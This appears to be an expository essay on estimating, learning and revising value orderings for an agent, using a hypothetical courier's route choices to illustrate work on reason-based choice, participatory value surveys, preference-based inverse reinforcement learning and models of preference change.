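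A weighing relation can also be inconsistent without any choice revealing it. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) describe a buyer choosing among three cars: one fast and big, one fast and green, and one big and green. The buyer's preferences are transitive whichever properties matter, yet the weighing relation ranks fast alone above big alone, big alone above green alone, and green alone above fast alone. No car on the market has just one of these properties, so the buyer never has to compare all three single properties at once. If such cars existed, a buyer who cared about all three properties would have to rank them transitively, which would rule out the cycle. Likewise, the courier's underlying ranking may be unsound even if there are no cycles among the routes it has met so far.

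In *A Logic of Evaluation*, Lorini (2021) derives preferences from values without ranking the values. An agent's values are conditions that a situation may or may not satisfy. One situation is at least as good as another exactly when it satisfies every value that the other satisfies. The logic also represents what the agent knows, so it can be used to prove which actions the agent can rationally choose. In Lorini's example, two robots each value having a full battery and not exploiting the other, but the path to the charging station is blocked. Each knows that the path will be clear only if one of them clears it, and that leaving the work to the other counts as exploitation. It follows that each robot can rationally choose to clear the path but can't rationally choose to leave it blocked.

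If a score of 7 or more satisfies a value, C satisfies all four of the courier's values, A satisfies safety and punctuality, and B satisfies safety and quiet. C is best, and A and B are incomparable. If the threshold is 8, C no longer satisfies safety, and no two routes are comparable. Lorini leaves two extensions for later work. One counts the values each situation satisfies, which would favor C at either threshold but would treat safety and quiet as equally important. The other gives the values different priorities. With the courier's ordering and a threshold of 8, a lexicographic version would put A above B, because punctuality outranks quiet, and C would again come last.

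## Estimating a first ordering from choices and stated reasons

The courier's designers wrote down safety ≻ punctuality ∼ economy ≻ quiet from their own judgement. They could instead estimate an ordering from what the people affected choose and say. But one choice can serve several values. Someone who puts solar panels on a roof may care about the climate, the electricity bill, both or neither. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* to argue for collecting people's reasons along with their choices. They rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing is "deliberatively consequential", meaning that someone who values a thing treats considerations about it as reasons when deciding. If so, people's explanations of their deliberate choices should reveal the values behind them.

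Their data come from a survey in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, which wanted residents' advice on energy policy in spring 2020. Each of 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies:

1. the municipality takes the lead;
2. residents do it themselves;
3. the market decides;
4. large-scale generation in a few places;
5. energy storage;
6. becoming a major energy supplier.

Of these participants, 876 explained at least one allocation, and together they wrote 3,229 reasons. Four annotators marked the values in the reasons and settled on a list of 18. Liscio and colleagues kept five common ones: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (someone clearly in charge), cooperation and self-determination.

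### Turning points into scores

A value-option matrix VO has a row for each value and a column for each option. An entry is 1 if the value is relevant to the option and 0 if it isn't. Everyone starts with the same matrix, which links a value to an option if at least 20 of the reasons given for that option mention the value. If C is the column of points that a participant gave to the options, the scores of the values are

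U = VO × C.

Each value's score is therefore the sum of the points on the options linked to it. Here is the starting matrix, with the scores for a participant who gave points (30, 40, 10, 20, 0, 0).

| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
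| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 70 |

Sorting the scores gives cost-effectiveness ≻ nature ≻ leadership ∼ cooperation ≻ self-determination. If the participant mentions cooperation but not leadership in their reasons, cooperation moves ahead of leadership.

All five values are linked to options 1 and 2, so points given to those options raise every score equally and don't affect the ordering. On average, participants gave these two options more than half of their points. Cost-effectiveness is linked to every option, so it ranks first or joint first for everybody. Nature has every link that self-determination has, and cooperation has every link that leadership has, so nature can't rank below self-determination and cooperation can't rank below leadership. The matrix therefore prevents six of the ten comparisons from being reversed, however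 the participant divides the points.

The result also depends on the cut-off of 20. Cooperation came up in 17 reasons for option 4. With a cut-off of 17, it would have been linked to that option, gained 20 more points, and tied for first place in the example.

### Five ways to combine choices and reasons

Liscio and colleagues compare five methods. To see how they differ, take another participant with the same points, who explains option 1 by leadership and option 2 by self-determination and gives no other reasons.

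| Method | Assumption | Ordering for this participant |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | The points fully reflect the participant's values | cost ≻ nature ≻ leadership ∼ cooperation ≻ self-determination |
| Reasons only | Values that come up more often matter more | leadership ∼ self-determination ≻ cost ∼ nature ∼ cooperation |
| Reasons as tie-breakers | Choices settle everything except ties | cost ≻ nature ≻ leadership ≻ cooperation ≻ self-determination |
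| Reasons over choices | A higher-ranked value that the reason leaves out had no bearing on that option | self-determination ≻ leadership ∼ cooperation ≻ cost ≻ nature |
| Reasons per option | A value given as a reason for one option may not bear on another | cost ≻ nature ≻ cooperation ≻ leadership ∼ self-determination |

The last two methods change the matrix. "Reasons over choices" starts from the choices-only ordering. This participant explained option 1 by leadership, so the method deletes that option's links to cost-effectiveness and nature, which both rank above leadership. For option 2 it deletes the links to all four values that rank above self-determination. The new scores, in the order of the matrix, are (30, 20, 40, 40, 70). (These follow the paper's pseudocode. Its prose would protect leadership from the second deletion, because the participant mentions leadership elsewhere,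 and leadership would then come first with 80.)

"Reasons per option" looks for conflicts between reasons. The reason for option 1 suggests that leadership matters more than self-determination, and the reason for option 2 suggests the opposite. The method resolves this conflict by deleting the links between self-determination and option 1 and between leadership and option 2. Both values drop to 40 points, behind three values that the participant never mentioned. This is odd because only a value that the participant mentions can lose a link, so mentioning a value can only lower its score.

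Liscio and colleagues also test a combined method, which applies "reasons per option", then "reasons over choices", then the tie-breaker.

### Comparing the orderings with human judgement

Two evaluators who knew the survey read participants' points and reasons and judged pairs of values. For each pair, they could rank one value higher, call the two equal, or answer "I do not know". They answered "I do not know" in 281 of their 1,047 judgements. None of the five methods can give that answer. Each produces a complete weak order even for a participant who wrote a single line, so some of its ties reflect a lack of evidence rather than equal importance.

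The two evaluators were informed people reading the same answers, and both gave a usable judgment on 269 of the same pairs. They agreed on 122 and disagreed on 147, for a kappa of 0.247, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A common convention calls this "fair" agreement, even though they disagreed on more than half the pairs.

On the 122 agreed pairs, the combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as choices alone, so choices alone can have matched at most 46. Reasons alone did almost as well as the combined method, so most of the gain seems to come from using the reasons, and little from reconciling them with the points. The tie-breaker barely changed the choices-only orderings, and "reasons per option" did slightly worse than choices alone. Choices and reasons disagreed sharply about leadership, which was at the bottom of the average ranking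 from choices and at the top of the one from reasons.

This comparison with the evaluators' judgments can show whether a program interprets a questionnaire as an informed outsider would, but not whether the ordering matches the participant's own, because nobody asked the participants. It also favors methods that use reasons, since the evaluators could see the reasons. The pairs came from orderings on which the methods disagreed, so the match rates don't measure accuracy on typical pairs. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that asking the participants would be the most effective check.

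The team did design a way to consult participants. In a live survey, a language model would label the values in each reason, and the system would ask some participants to correct its labels, starting with those whose choices-only and reasons-only orderings were furthest apart in Kemeny distance. The team simulated this with the existing labels, adding 39 participants per round. The strategy did no better than picking participants at random or picking the reasons whose labels the model was least sure of.

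Two features of the data help explain this null result. First, the average distance between a participant's two orderings was 8 out of a possible 20, so nearly everyone looked inconsistent. Second, someone who writes little gets a reasons-only ordering made up mostly of ties. Five tied values are at distance 10 from any strict ordering, so a participant who said almost nothing looked more conflicted than the average participant. Recording gaps as ties therefore led the strategy to pick people who had written fewer reasons than average, and each round added fewer labels as a result.

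### Two faults that matter for repeated use

The combined method's result depends on the order of its steps. For the participant in the table above, it gives

leadership ∼ self-determination ≻ cost ≻ nature ≻ cooperation.

Swapping the first two steps gives

self-determination ≻ leadership ≻ cooperation ≻ cost ≻ nature.

The points and reasons are the same, but cooperation moves from last place to third and the tie at the top disappears. Cooperation keeps more of its links in the second case because it still ties with leadership when "reasons over choices" runs, and that step only penalises values ranked strictly higher. Liscio and colleagues tried both sequences and kept the one that agreed better with the evaluators. That is a reasonable way to choose, but it probably overstates the method's success a little, because the same judgements are used to measure that success. The comparison also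 gives no reason to expect the same sequence to work best on another survey.

The other fault is that updates only delete links, so a value can rise only because others fall, and a link missing from the starting matrix can never appear. The starting matrix has 21 links, and participants have an average of 15.71 left after the combined method.

Suppose the courier's designers ask a resident to divide 100 points between a lower speed limit, which they link to safety and economy, and electric vans, which they link to economy and quiet. The resident gives 70 points to the speed limit, "so that I can sleep", and 30 to the vans without comment. The initial scores are economy 100, safety 70, quiet 30 and punctuality 0. "Reasons over choices" then deletes both of the speed limit's links, because safety and economy rank above quiet and the resident didn't mention them. This leaves economy and quiet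 at 30, and safety and punctuality at 0. The 70 points that the resident gave for the sake of quiet no longer count toward any value. A rule that could add a link from the speed limit to quiet would have given quiet 100.

If the designers repeat the survey next year from the updated matrix, the speed limit will have no link to safety, and a resident who writes about accidents can't restore that link. Liscio and colleagues warn that repeated use needs a different strategy to keep the matrix from emptying and the latest round from accidentally overriding earlier ones.

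### Learning what each value means

A 0 or 1 in a matrix can't express how well an option serves a value. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a number A_v(e), the alignment of option e with value v. They call the list of these functions, one per value, a grounding, because it fixes what the values mean in a particular setting. An agent's weights then combine the alignments into a single score:

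score(e) = w₁A₁(e) + … + wₘAₘ(e).

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use "value system" for the resulting ranking of options, while Liscio and colleagues use it for a ranking of values.

In one of their examples, a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. The alignments with efficiency and sustainability are (−1.8, −2.0) for a route through the city center and (−2.1, −1.2) for a highway, so the routes score −5.6 and −5.4. The driver takes the highway, although it is worse for efficiency, the more important value. But "twice as much" depends on the units, as the sums of the courier's scores did. If the efficiency numbers were twice as large, weights of 1 and 1 would reproduce the same choices, and the two values would appear to tie. Weights order the values only if the alignments are on comparable scales.

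The program learns in two stages. For the grounding, experts compare pairs of options on one value at a time and say how much better one is. The program treats each answer as a number y between 0 and 1 that should equal

y = exp A(e) / (exp A(e) + exp A(e′)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons. An answer of 0.5 means the two options serve the value equally well. A neural network for each value adjusts its alignments until they reproduce the answers.

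The experts have to give degrees because rankings alone don't determine the alignments. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this matters. The first value ranks three options e₁ ≻ e₃ ≻ e₂, the second ranks them e₂ ≻ e₃ ≻ e₁, and the agent's own preference is e₁ ≻ e₂ ≻ e₃. Let e₁ have alignments (1, 0) and e₂ have (0, 1). If e₃ has (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the agent's preference, with scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If e₃ has (0.3, 0.7), both single-value rankings stay the same, but no weights reproduce the agent's preference. Preferring e₁ to e₂ requires w₁ > w₂, while preferring e₂ to e₃ requires w₂ > 0.3w₁ + 0.7w₂, which means w₂ > w₁. If the experts give exact degrees and a chain of comparisons connects all the options, the learned alignments can differ from the true ones only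 by a constant, which changes no preference.

The second stage uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the weights from an agent's behavior. The program guesses some weights and calculates how often an agent with those weights would take each action in each situation. It compares these counts with the observed agent's. If the observed behavior serves a value better than the predicted behavior does, the program raises the weight on that value. It then repeats the process.

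One test simulated a fire in a high-rise building, with 1,200 possible states and two values. Professionalism favors good firefighting practice, and proximity favors saving lives at all costs. Six simulated firefighters weighted these values differently, from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The program recovered every weight to within 0.002 and predicted over 99% of the firefighters' preferences between random pairs of action sequences. It took the action counts from each firefighter's exact policy instead of a sample of observed behavior, an advantage nobody would have outside a simulation.

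### Why different weights fit the same choices

The second test used 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values: sustainability (low fuel use), comfort (slower roads) and efficiency (short travel time). The program learned to choose the same routes as each of ten simulated drivers, except where routes tied, but it often got the weights wrong. For a driver with weights (0, 0.33, 0.67), it estimated (0.15, 0.41, 0.45), giving 15% of the total weight to a value the driver ignored.

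The cause is that faster roads in this network also use less fuel. Suppose the two values match perfectly, so that every route has the same alignment with sustainability as with efficiency. Only the sum of their weights then affects the score. Weights of (0, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) produce identical choices on every route, but the first gives

efficiency ≻ comfort ≻ sustainability

and the second gives

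comfort ≻ sustainability ∼ efficiency.

No number of observed trips could distinguish between these orderings. In the simulation, the match was imperfect, and the wrong weights showed up in comparisons between routes the driver wouldn't take. For the driver above, the program predicted 95% of preferences between random pairs of routes.

Too few choices can also leave the weights undetermined, even when the values don't rise and fall together. In the earlier example of the courier's three routes, the weights on punctuality, economy and quiet are 2, 2 and 1, and the courier picks route C whenever the weight on safety is below 14. Someone who sees it take C can't tell whether safety ranks above everything else or below quiet. Each further choice adds an inequality that the weights must satisfy, but usually a range of weights satisfies all of them.

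This is a particular problem for ties. If some weights satisfy a finite list of strict preferences, slightly different weights satisfy them too, so strict preferences cannot establish that two weights are exactly equal. One of the ten simulated drivers weighted all three values equally, but the program's average estimate was (0.335, 0.351, 0.314), which, taken literally, is a strict ordering with comfort first. Recovering the tie requires a rule for how close two weights must be to count as equal, which statistical models of ties can provide.

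Liscio and colleagues cite an argument by Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) that we can't infer from behavior alone both what people want and how rationally they pursue it. A resident who keeps choosing the noisy van may not mind the noise, or may not have thought about it.

Better questions can solve some of these problems, but more data of the same kind won't solve any of them. If quieter vans are also cheaper to run, the courier's designers could ask residents about a quiet van that costs more. Stated reasons also help. The owner of the solar panels can say that the electricity bill was the reason for buying them, though people sometimes give reasons that sound better than their real ones.

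### Estimating weights for groups

A town's residents won't all share one set of weights. The 2025 paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore learns one grounding for the whole society and separate weights for each group within it. The program assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices, refits the weights and the grounding, and repeats. The program gives priority to the grounding, so it can't improve its predictions by contradicting what people said about a single value. An outer loop makes random changes to avoid getting stuck on a poor grouping. To compare groupings, the paper divides the disagreement between the two most similar groups by the average share of choices that the weights predict incorrectly.

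They tested this on real choices by 388 Swiss train passengers, each of whom chose between two connections nine times. The values were short travel time, low cost and comfort. With a single group, the learned weights reproduced 80.7% of the average passenger's choices. With three groups the figure rose to 84.5%:

| Group | Passengers (average) | Main weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | comfort 0.92 |
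| 2 | 88 | time 0.70, comfort 0.26 |
| 3 | 38 | cost 0.89 |

The program had no data on why people were travelling, but business trips made up 23% of the second group against 9% overall, and shopping trips made up 16% of the third against 8%. This is some evidence that the groups are real.

The weights on comfort are harder to believe. In the single-group run, comfort received 99% of the weight, which would mean that Swiss passengers care about almost nothing else. The researchers defined a connection as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where these pointed in different directions, they let the program decide which connection was more comfortable. They suggest that the program used this freedom to fit the passengers' choices better, so the weight on "comfort" could include concerns that had nothing to do with comfort. The same freedom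 may account for some of the 0.92 weight in the large first group. A loosely defined value can therefore come first in an estimated ordering because the program can adjust its definition to fit the choices.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to sequences of actions. As it learns, the program tries out behavior in a simulation, picks pairs of its own action sequences, and asks agents which they prefer overall and which serves each value better. In a smaller version of the firefighter test, with 15 simulated agents, the resulting weights and grounding reproduced 96.8% of the agents' preferences on held-out pairs. A version that learned only from a fixed set of comparisons reached 91.5%, but the behavior it produced was useless. Its worst loss of utility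 across the agents' possible weights was about 45, against 0.12 for the version that asked questions. The fixed comparisons contained too little information about the situations that the program's own behavior led to.

Even with questions, the program sometimes learned two sets of weights that expressed different preferences but led to the same behavior. In a driving simulation with three values, it reproduced 90.8% of preferences, but its grounding for comfort matched only 75% of the agents' judgements about comfort. The method also needs many answers. With the paper's settings for the firefighter test, the program shows 300 pairs to each of 11 simulated agents on each of 400 occasions. Each agent gives three answers per pair, one overall and one for each of the two values, which comes to about 4 million answers. The courier's designers would have to work with far fewer answers from the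 residents.

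## Deciding whether new evidence bears on facts or on priorities

A month after the courier starts work, residents along route A begin to complain about the noise of its van. Complaints can have at least four causes, and only two of them call for a new ranking of values, so the obvious response of moving quiet up the ordering may be wrong.

Routes A and B tie at 8 on safety, A leads by one point on punctuality and economy combined, and B leads 9 to 2 on quiet. Suppose the courier uses the lexicographic rule that adds scores inside the tied level, and so takes A.

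| Diagnosis | What to change | New choice | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is louder than the designers thought | A's quiet score, say from 2 to 0 | still A | a sound meter outside the bedrooms |
| Noise harms another value, for example because tired residents drive badly | A's safety score, say from 8 to 7 | B | residents object at night, but not to equally loud noise that wakes nobody |
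| Quiet always mattered more than the ordering implied | quiet moves up to tie with punctuality and economy | B | residents who know how loud the van is, and what the noise does, still rank quiet higher and say the same about last year |
| Tastes have shifted | quiet moves up, from now on | B | the same people knew the same facts last year, ranked quiet lower, and stand by that answer for last year |

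(The tastes in the last row are the courier's own only in a loose sense. Its ordering stands for what its designers and the residents care about.)

Correcting the loudness score alone changes nothing here, because the rule chooses a route before it compares them on quiet. The other three diagnoses all move the courier to B, so the designers can't tell them apart by its choice of route. To distinguish a side effect from a mistake about importance, they need a case where the noise has no side effect. The difference between a mistake and a shift in tastes matters mainly for old data. Last year's survey was misleading if the ordering was wrong all along, but accurate for its time if tastes shifted, in which case this year's may go out of date too.

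### When a preference reverses and the priorities don't

Lang and van der Torre, in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, model the factual diagnoses with two orderings. Someone wants to eat the sushi on a plate, learns that the fish is old, and no longer wants to. There are two propositions, "I eat it" and "the fish is fresh", so there are four possible states. A model is a triple ⟨W, ≽N, ≽P⟩, where W is the set of states and both relations are weak orders on it. s ≽N t means that s is at least as plausible as t, and s ≽P t means that s is at least as good. At the start:

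- plausibility: both fresh states tie, above both stale states;
- preference: eat fresh ≻ leave fresh ∼ leave stale ≻ eat stale.

Neither ordering directly ranks eating against not eating, because the orderings rank single states and each of these propositions is true in two. The model needs a lifting rule, which turns a ranking of states into a ranking of propositions. Here the agent compares the most plausible state in which it eats with the most plausible state in which it doesn't. At first these are "eat fresh" and "leave fresh", so it prefers to eat. The news about the fish moves the stale states to the top of the plausibility ordering but leaves the preference ordering ≽P unchanged. The agent now compares "eat stale" with "leave stale" and prefers not to eat.

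A change in the world can have the same effect as a corrected belief. In another of Lang and van der Torre's examples, someone who wants a walk stops wanting one when it starts to rain. Likewise, route A may have become louder since the designers scored it.

Lang and van der Torre add that whether the preference over states changes depends on the model's language. If the model had no proposition about freshness, its only states would be eating and not eating, and their order would reverse. So a courier whose model has no variable for loudness has to record a noisy street as a change in its priorities.

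Often several states tie as most plausible, and the agent has to compare sets. Lang and van der Torre consider three rules for when a set X beats a set Y:

- strong: every state in X is better than every state in Y;
- optimistic: the best state in X is better than the best in Y;
- pessimistic: the worst state in X is better than the worst in Y.

Which preferences survive new evidence depends on this choice and on how the evidence changes the plausibility ordering. Suppose the evidence doesn't change the order among the states that fit it, or among the states that don't. Suppose also that if a state that fits was at least as plausible as one that doesn't, it becomes strictly more plausible. The table shows what then happens to a preference for x over not-x.

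| The agent learns | Strong | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| that x is true, or that x is false | survives | survives | survives |
| something it expected both with x and without x | survives | survives | survives |
| something that rules out some of the most plausible states without x, and no state with x | survives | survives | may fail |
| something that rules out some of the most plausible states with x, and no state without x | survives | may fail | survives |
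| something it considered open both with x and without x | survives | may fail | may fail |

For example, a pessimistic courier may avoid route B only because roadworks there might make it very loud. If it learns there are no roadworks, B's worst case improves and the preference can reverse. Under the strong rule, the preference couldn't reverse, because every plausible state on the preferred route was already better than every plausible state on B.

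It would be convenient if a preference could change only after a surprise. The designers could then infer that if the courier fully expected the complaints and its preferences changed anyway, its priorities must have moved. Unfortunately the principle doesn't hold in general. Suppose the courier normally takes the motorway and gets no complaints, but would expect complaints if it took the back road. It ranks the states

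back road, no complaints ≻ motorway, no complaints ≻ back road, complaints ≻ motorway, complaints.

It prefers the motorway, because it compares the second state with the third. A dispatcher now tells it that there will be no complaints tonight. The courier already believed this, since it expected to be on the motorway. But if the news makes every state without complaints more plausible than every state with them, the courier now compares the second state with the first, and prefers the back road. (This has the structure of Lang and van der Torre's own counterexample.)

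They give two ways to restore the principle. One is to require that expected news leave the plausibility ordering unchanged. The other is to adopt Boutilier's way of focusing, which compares options only within the most plausible states overall. Expected news then changes no preference as long as it doesn't change which states are most plausible. But under this second approach, an agent would lose a preference as soon as it learned that the preference was satisfied. For example, a courier certain to take the motorway would have no preference between the motorway and the back road, because none of the most plausible states would include taking the back road.

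### Which lifting rules keep the ranking transitive

All three rules give transitive strict preferences when the states form a weak order. In a finite weak order, there are two equivalent ways to say that the best state in Y is at least as good as the best state in X. The first is that some single state in Y is at least as good as every state in X. The second is that each state in X has some state in Y at least as good as it. These can disagree when the ranking has gaps. Suppose X consists of the motorway and the back road, with no ranking between them. Then X is at least as good as itself by the second wording but not by the first, because neither state is at least as good as both.

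In *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting*, Xiaochen Chang (2026) checks a long list of such rules on preorders, which allow gaps. (This is not the Chang who argued for parity.) The results for the simplest cases are below.

| Y is at least as good as X when | Result |
|---|---|
| every state in Y is at least as good as every state in X | not reflexive |
| some state in Y is at least as good as every state in X | not reflexive |
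| each state in X has some state in Y at least as good as it | reflexive and transitive |
| each state in Y is at least as good as some state in X | reflexive and transitive |
| both of the previous two conditions hold | reflexive and transitive |
| some state in Y is at least as good as some state in X | not transitive |

The last rule can produce an intransitive ranking even without gaps. Suppose X contains one state worth 5, Y contains two states worth 1 and 9, and Z contains one state worth 2. Y is at least as good as X because 9 is greater than 5, and Z is at least as good as Y because 2 is greater than 1, but Z isn't at least as good as X.

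Chang also proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary lifting rule preserves reflexivity, and that none can decide whether it preserves transitivity. But any rule of the form "Y passes every test that X passes" preserves both, because implication is reflexive and transitive. The third rule in the table has this form. For each state z, the test is whether a set contains something at least as good as z. A designer who builds a rule from tests like this doesn't need to check it for either property.

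Another of Chang's theorems adds a fifth diagnosis to the courier's four. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to choose the certain programme when the description is about survivors, and the gamble when it is about deaths. Chang suggests that people rank the outcomes the same way in both cases but lift that ranking to the programmes in different ways. They compare the worst outcomes (200 saved against none) when they read about survivors, and the best (200 against 600) when they read about deaths. Chang offers this as an interpretation and doesn't test it against rival explanations of framing.

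The theorem is that no change in the ranking of states can have the same effect as a change of lifting rule, provided both rules agree with the ranking when each set contains a single state. To give the same results, the two rankings would have to be identical, because on single states both rules reproduce the ranking they start from. Any remaining difference therefore lies in the rules. Suppose the courier's designers showed residents the loudest night on each route last year and the quietest night this year, and the residents' favorite route changed. The designers could find out whether the residents' priorities had changed too by asking about single, fully described nights, since the lifting rule doesn't affect those answers.

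### Whether basic priorities change at all

Some theorists deny that a good explanation ever requires tastes to change. Dietrich and List (2011) describe the standard theory of rational choice as allowing no genuine preference change. An example from Fenrong Liu helps compare the positions. Alice is looking for a flat and considers price more important than quality. She then wins ten million dollars in a lottery and now considers quality most important.

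In *Optimality, Belief and Preference*, De Jongh and Liu derive preferences from a sequence of priorities and distinguish changes in the sequence from changes in belief. On this approach, Alice's sequence has changed from putting price first to putting quality first. Lang and van der Torre are less sure how to classify the case. The win is a change in the world if the model includes Alice as part of the world; otherwise, her tastes have changed.

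Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, would treat Alice's tastes as unchanged. They propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and look for differences in prices and incomes whenever behavior differs. Prices here include the cost of producing the things households ultimately want, which they make from market goods, time and skill. That cost can change even when market prices stay the same. Someone who listens to a lot of good music gets better at appreciating it, so each hour yields more appreciation, and the person listens more with the same tastes as before. With heroin, past use reduces the euphoria from later doses, and if the user's demand for euphoria isn't very sensitive to its cost, heroin use rises while euphoria falls.

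Suppose Alice scores a flat by its quality plus the base-2 logarithm of the money she has left each month. One flat has quality 3 and costs $500 a month, and another has quality 5 and costs $900. On a monthly income of $1,000, the cheaper flat wins by about 11.97 to 11.64. On $100,000, the difference in rent is worth less than 0.01 points, and the better flat wins by almost 2. Her formula is the same at both incomes, so "price above quality" was a summary of her trade-offs at the lower income, not one of her basic priorities. The courier's preference for economy may be similar, since people mostly save money to spend it on something else. If its operator's budget tripled, quiet might come to rank above economy even though nobody's values had changed.

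The thesis is weak because it can be made to fit nearly any evidence. If no price or income has visibly changed, one can always suppose that some unobserved skill has. Stigler and Becker accept that the thesis can't be proved directly, and ask that it be judged on whether it produces better explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several reasons to think that preferences do change. Appetites vary with blood sugar and hormones, people remember liking different things as children, and self-restraint is hard to make sense of if nothing about one's motives can change. Experimental evidence is mixed. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2014), named after Stigler and Becker's paper, reports a field experiment that changed people's opportunities at random. Attitudes to risk and competition fitted Stigler and Becker's framework, but confidence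 seemed to depend on past experience.

Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, allows both kinds of change and works out the mathematics of the kind that beliefs cause. An agent has a probability p and a desirability v for each proposition. Let A₁, …, Aₙ be mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case. The desirability of X is then an average over the ways X could be true, v(X) = Σ v(XAᵢ) p(Aᵢ|X). If evidence shifts the probabilities of the Aᵢ, so that the new probability function is q, the new desirability is

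w(X) = Σ v(XAᵢ) q(Aᵢ|X) − k,

where k is the same for every X and so doesn't affect any comparison. It measures how much better or worse the world has turned out to be than the agent expected.

Bradley gives two examples of how beliefs can affect an option's appeal. Lunch at a friend's house becomes more attractive once you are certain that he will serve pizza and not his lasagne, because the belief is about the consequences of accepting. Eating outside becomes more attractive to someone with hay fever when the pollen count turns out to be low, although the pollen doesn't depend on where anybody eats.

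Suppose the courier values a quiet back road at 8, a loud one at 2, and the motorway at 5. If the back road has a 30% chance of being loud, its expected value is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2, and the courier takes it. If noise measurements raise that chance to 80%, the expected value drops to 3.2 and the courier switches to the motorway. The courier would also switch if the chance stayed at 30% but the value of a loud back road fell to −3, which would lower the expected value to 4.7. Both changes lead to the same choice, but only the second changes the conditional judgement of how bad the back road is *supposing that it is loud*.

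Bradley's formula applies only when such conditional attitudes stay fixed, so the designers can separate facts from priorities by asking residents conditional questions before and after the evidence arrives. The questions have to be about degree, such as how long a detour would be worth taking to avoid the noise. A yes-or-no question wouldn't distinguish the two cases above, because the courier would prefer the motorway to a loud back road in both.

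The test isn't perfect. Someone who learns there is a snake in the house by standing on it may form attitudes that the fact alone doesn't explain. Conditional probabilities can also change for good reasons. If you hear that someone is taking the bus, you may infer that they know it is reliable, and so think them less likely to be late if they take it. A changed answer to a conditional question suggests a change in priorities, but the designers should first check whether the residents now expect the same noise to have different consequences.

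Whether Alice's conditional preferences have changed depends on what she would have said before the draw if asked to suppose that she had won. If she would have put quality first, she has adopted the preference she already had on that supposition, like a dinner guest who brings white wine after hearing that there will be fish. If she sincerely expected to go on hunting for bargains, her conditional preferences have changed and Bradley's formula doesn't cover the case. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* orders its models by how much they allow to vary. The first explains every change by new information, the second also lets prior beliefs change, and the third is more general than both.

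Dietrich and List instead hold the weighing relation fixed, so preferences change when different properties come to motivate the agent. After suffering from gallstones, for example, someone may choose food for its health benefits and stop caring whether it tastes rich. They give three reasons why new information can't explain every such change. First, an agent that learns by Bayes's rule must already have given some probability to whatever it learns, so it can't become aware of something entirely new. Second, such an agent has no reason to guard against its own later preferences, but a recovering alcoholic may stay out of a bar because they expect the wine to be more tempting once they're inside. Third, information accumulates, so learning can't easily explain why someone's preferences switch back and forth with the setting.

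Suppose the only relevant properties are "cheap" and "good". In their model, if both motivate Alice before and after the win, the ranking of {cheap} against {good} in the weighing relation is fixed, so her preference can't reverse. One of the properties must therefore not motivate her at all either before or after the win. Either she used to be indifferent between good and bad flats at the same price, or she is now indifferent between cheap and expensive flats of the same quality. Neither sounds much like Alice, who only changed which property came first. One could add a third property, such as leaving her short of money, but that brings the explanation close to Stigler and Becker's.

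Sven Ove Hansson's approach starts from a change of taste, such as someone growing tired of mustard A and coming to prefer mustard B. The input is the new preference itself, and the rest of the ordering adjusts to stay consistent, with no beliefs involved. For Alice, the input would be "quality above price". This describes what happened but not why, so the model can't predict what she would do if she lost the money. Stigler and Becker's account predicts that she would put price first again. Bradley's predicts the same if her preferences conditional on being poor haven't changed.

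A new preference alone may not determine the whole ordering. *Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2011) describes a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, but then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Three strict orderings fit the new preference, and Bradley's model for pure changes of taste doesn't determine which one results.

I find no single account that covers everything.

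Stable tastes and a changed income best explain Alice's new priorities, because those priorities would probably disappear if she lost the money. The same explanation fits the mustard example poorly, since neither the price of mustard nor the diner's income has to change.

The courier's designers run the least expensive checks first, starting with sound measurements. Next, they look for side effects by comparing complaints about night deliveries with those about equally loud ones at midday. Then they ask residents the conditional question of how much more they would pay per delivery for a quieter van, given this much noise and nobody losing sleep. Suppose most residents name a price well above what the designers' ordering implies and say they would have paid it last year too, though their income hasn't changed and they don't expect the noise to have any new effects. Then the designers were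 wrong to rank economy above quiet, and correcting the route scores won't fix that mistake.

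## Raising one value with the least change to the rest

Suppose the residents' answers establish exactly one new comparison, quiet ≻ economy. This contradicts the courier's ordering, safety ≻ punctuality ∼ economy ≻ quiet, so the designers have to revise the ordering. The usual aim is to accept the new comparison and change as little else as possible.

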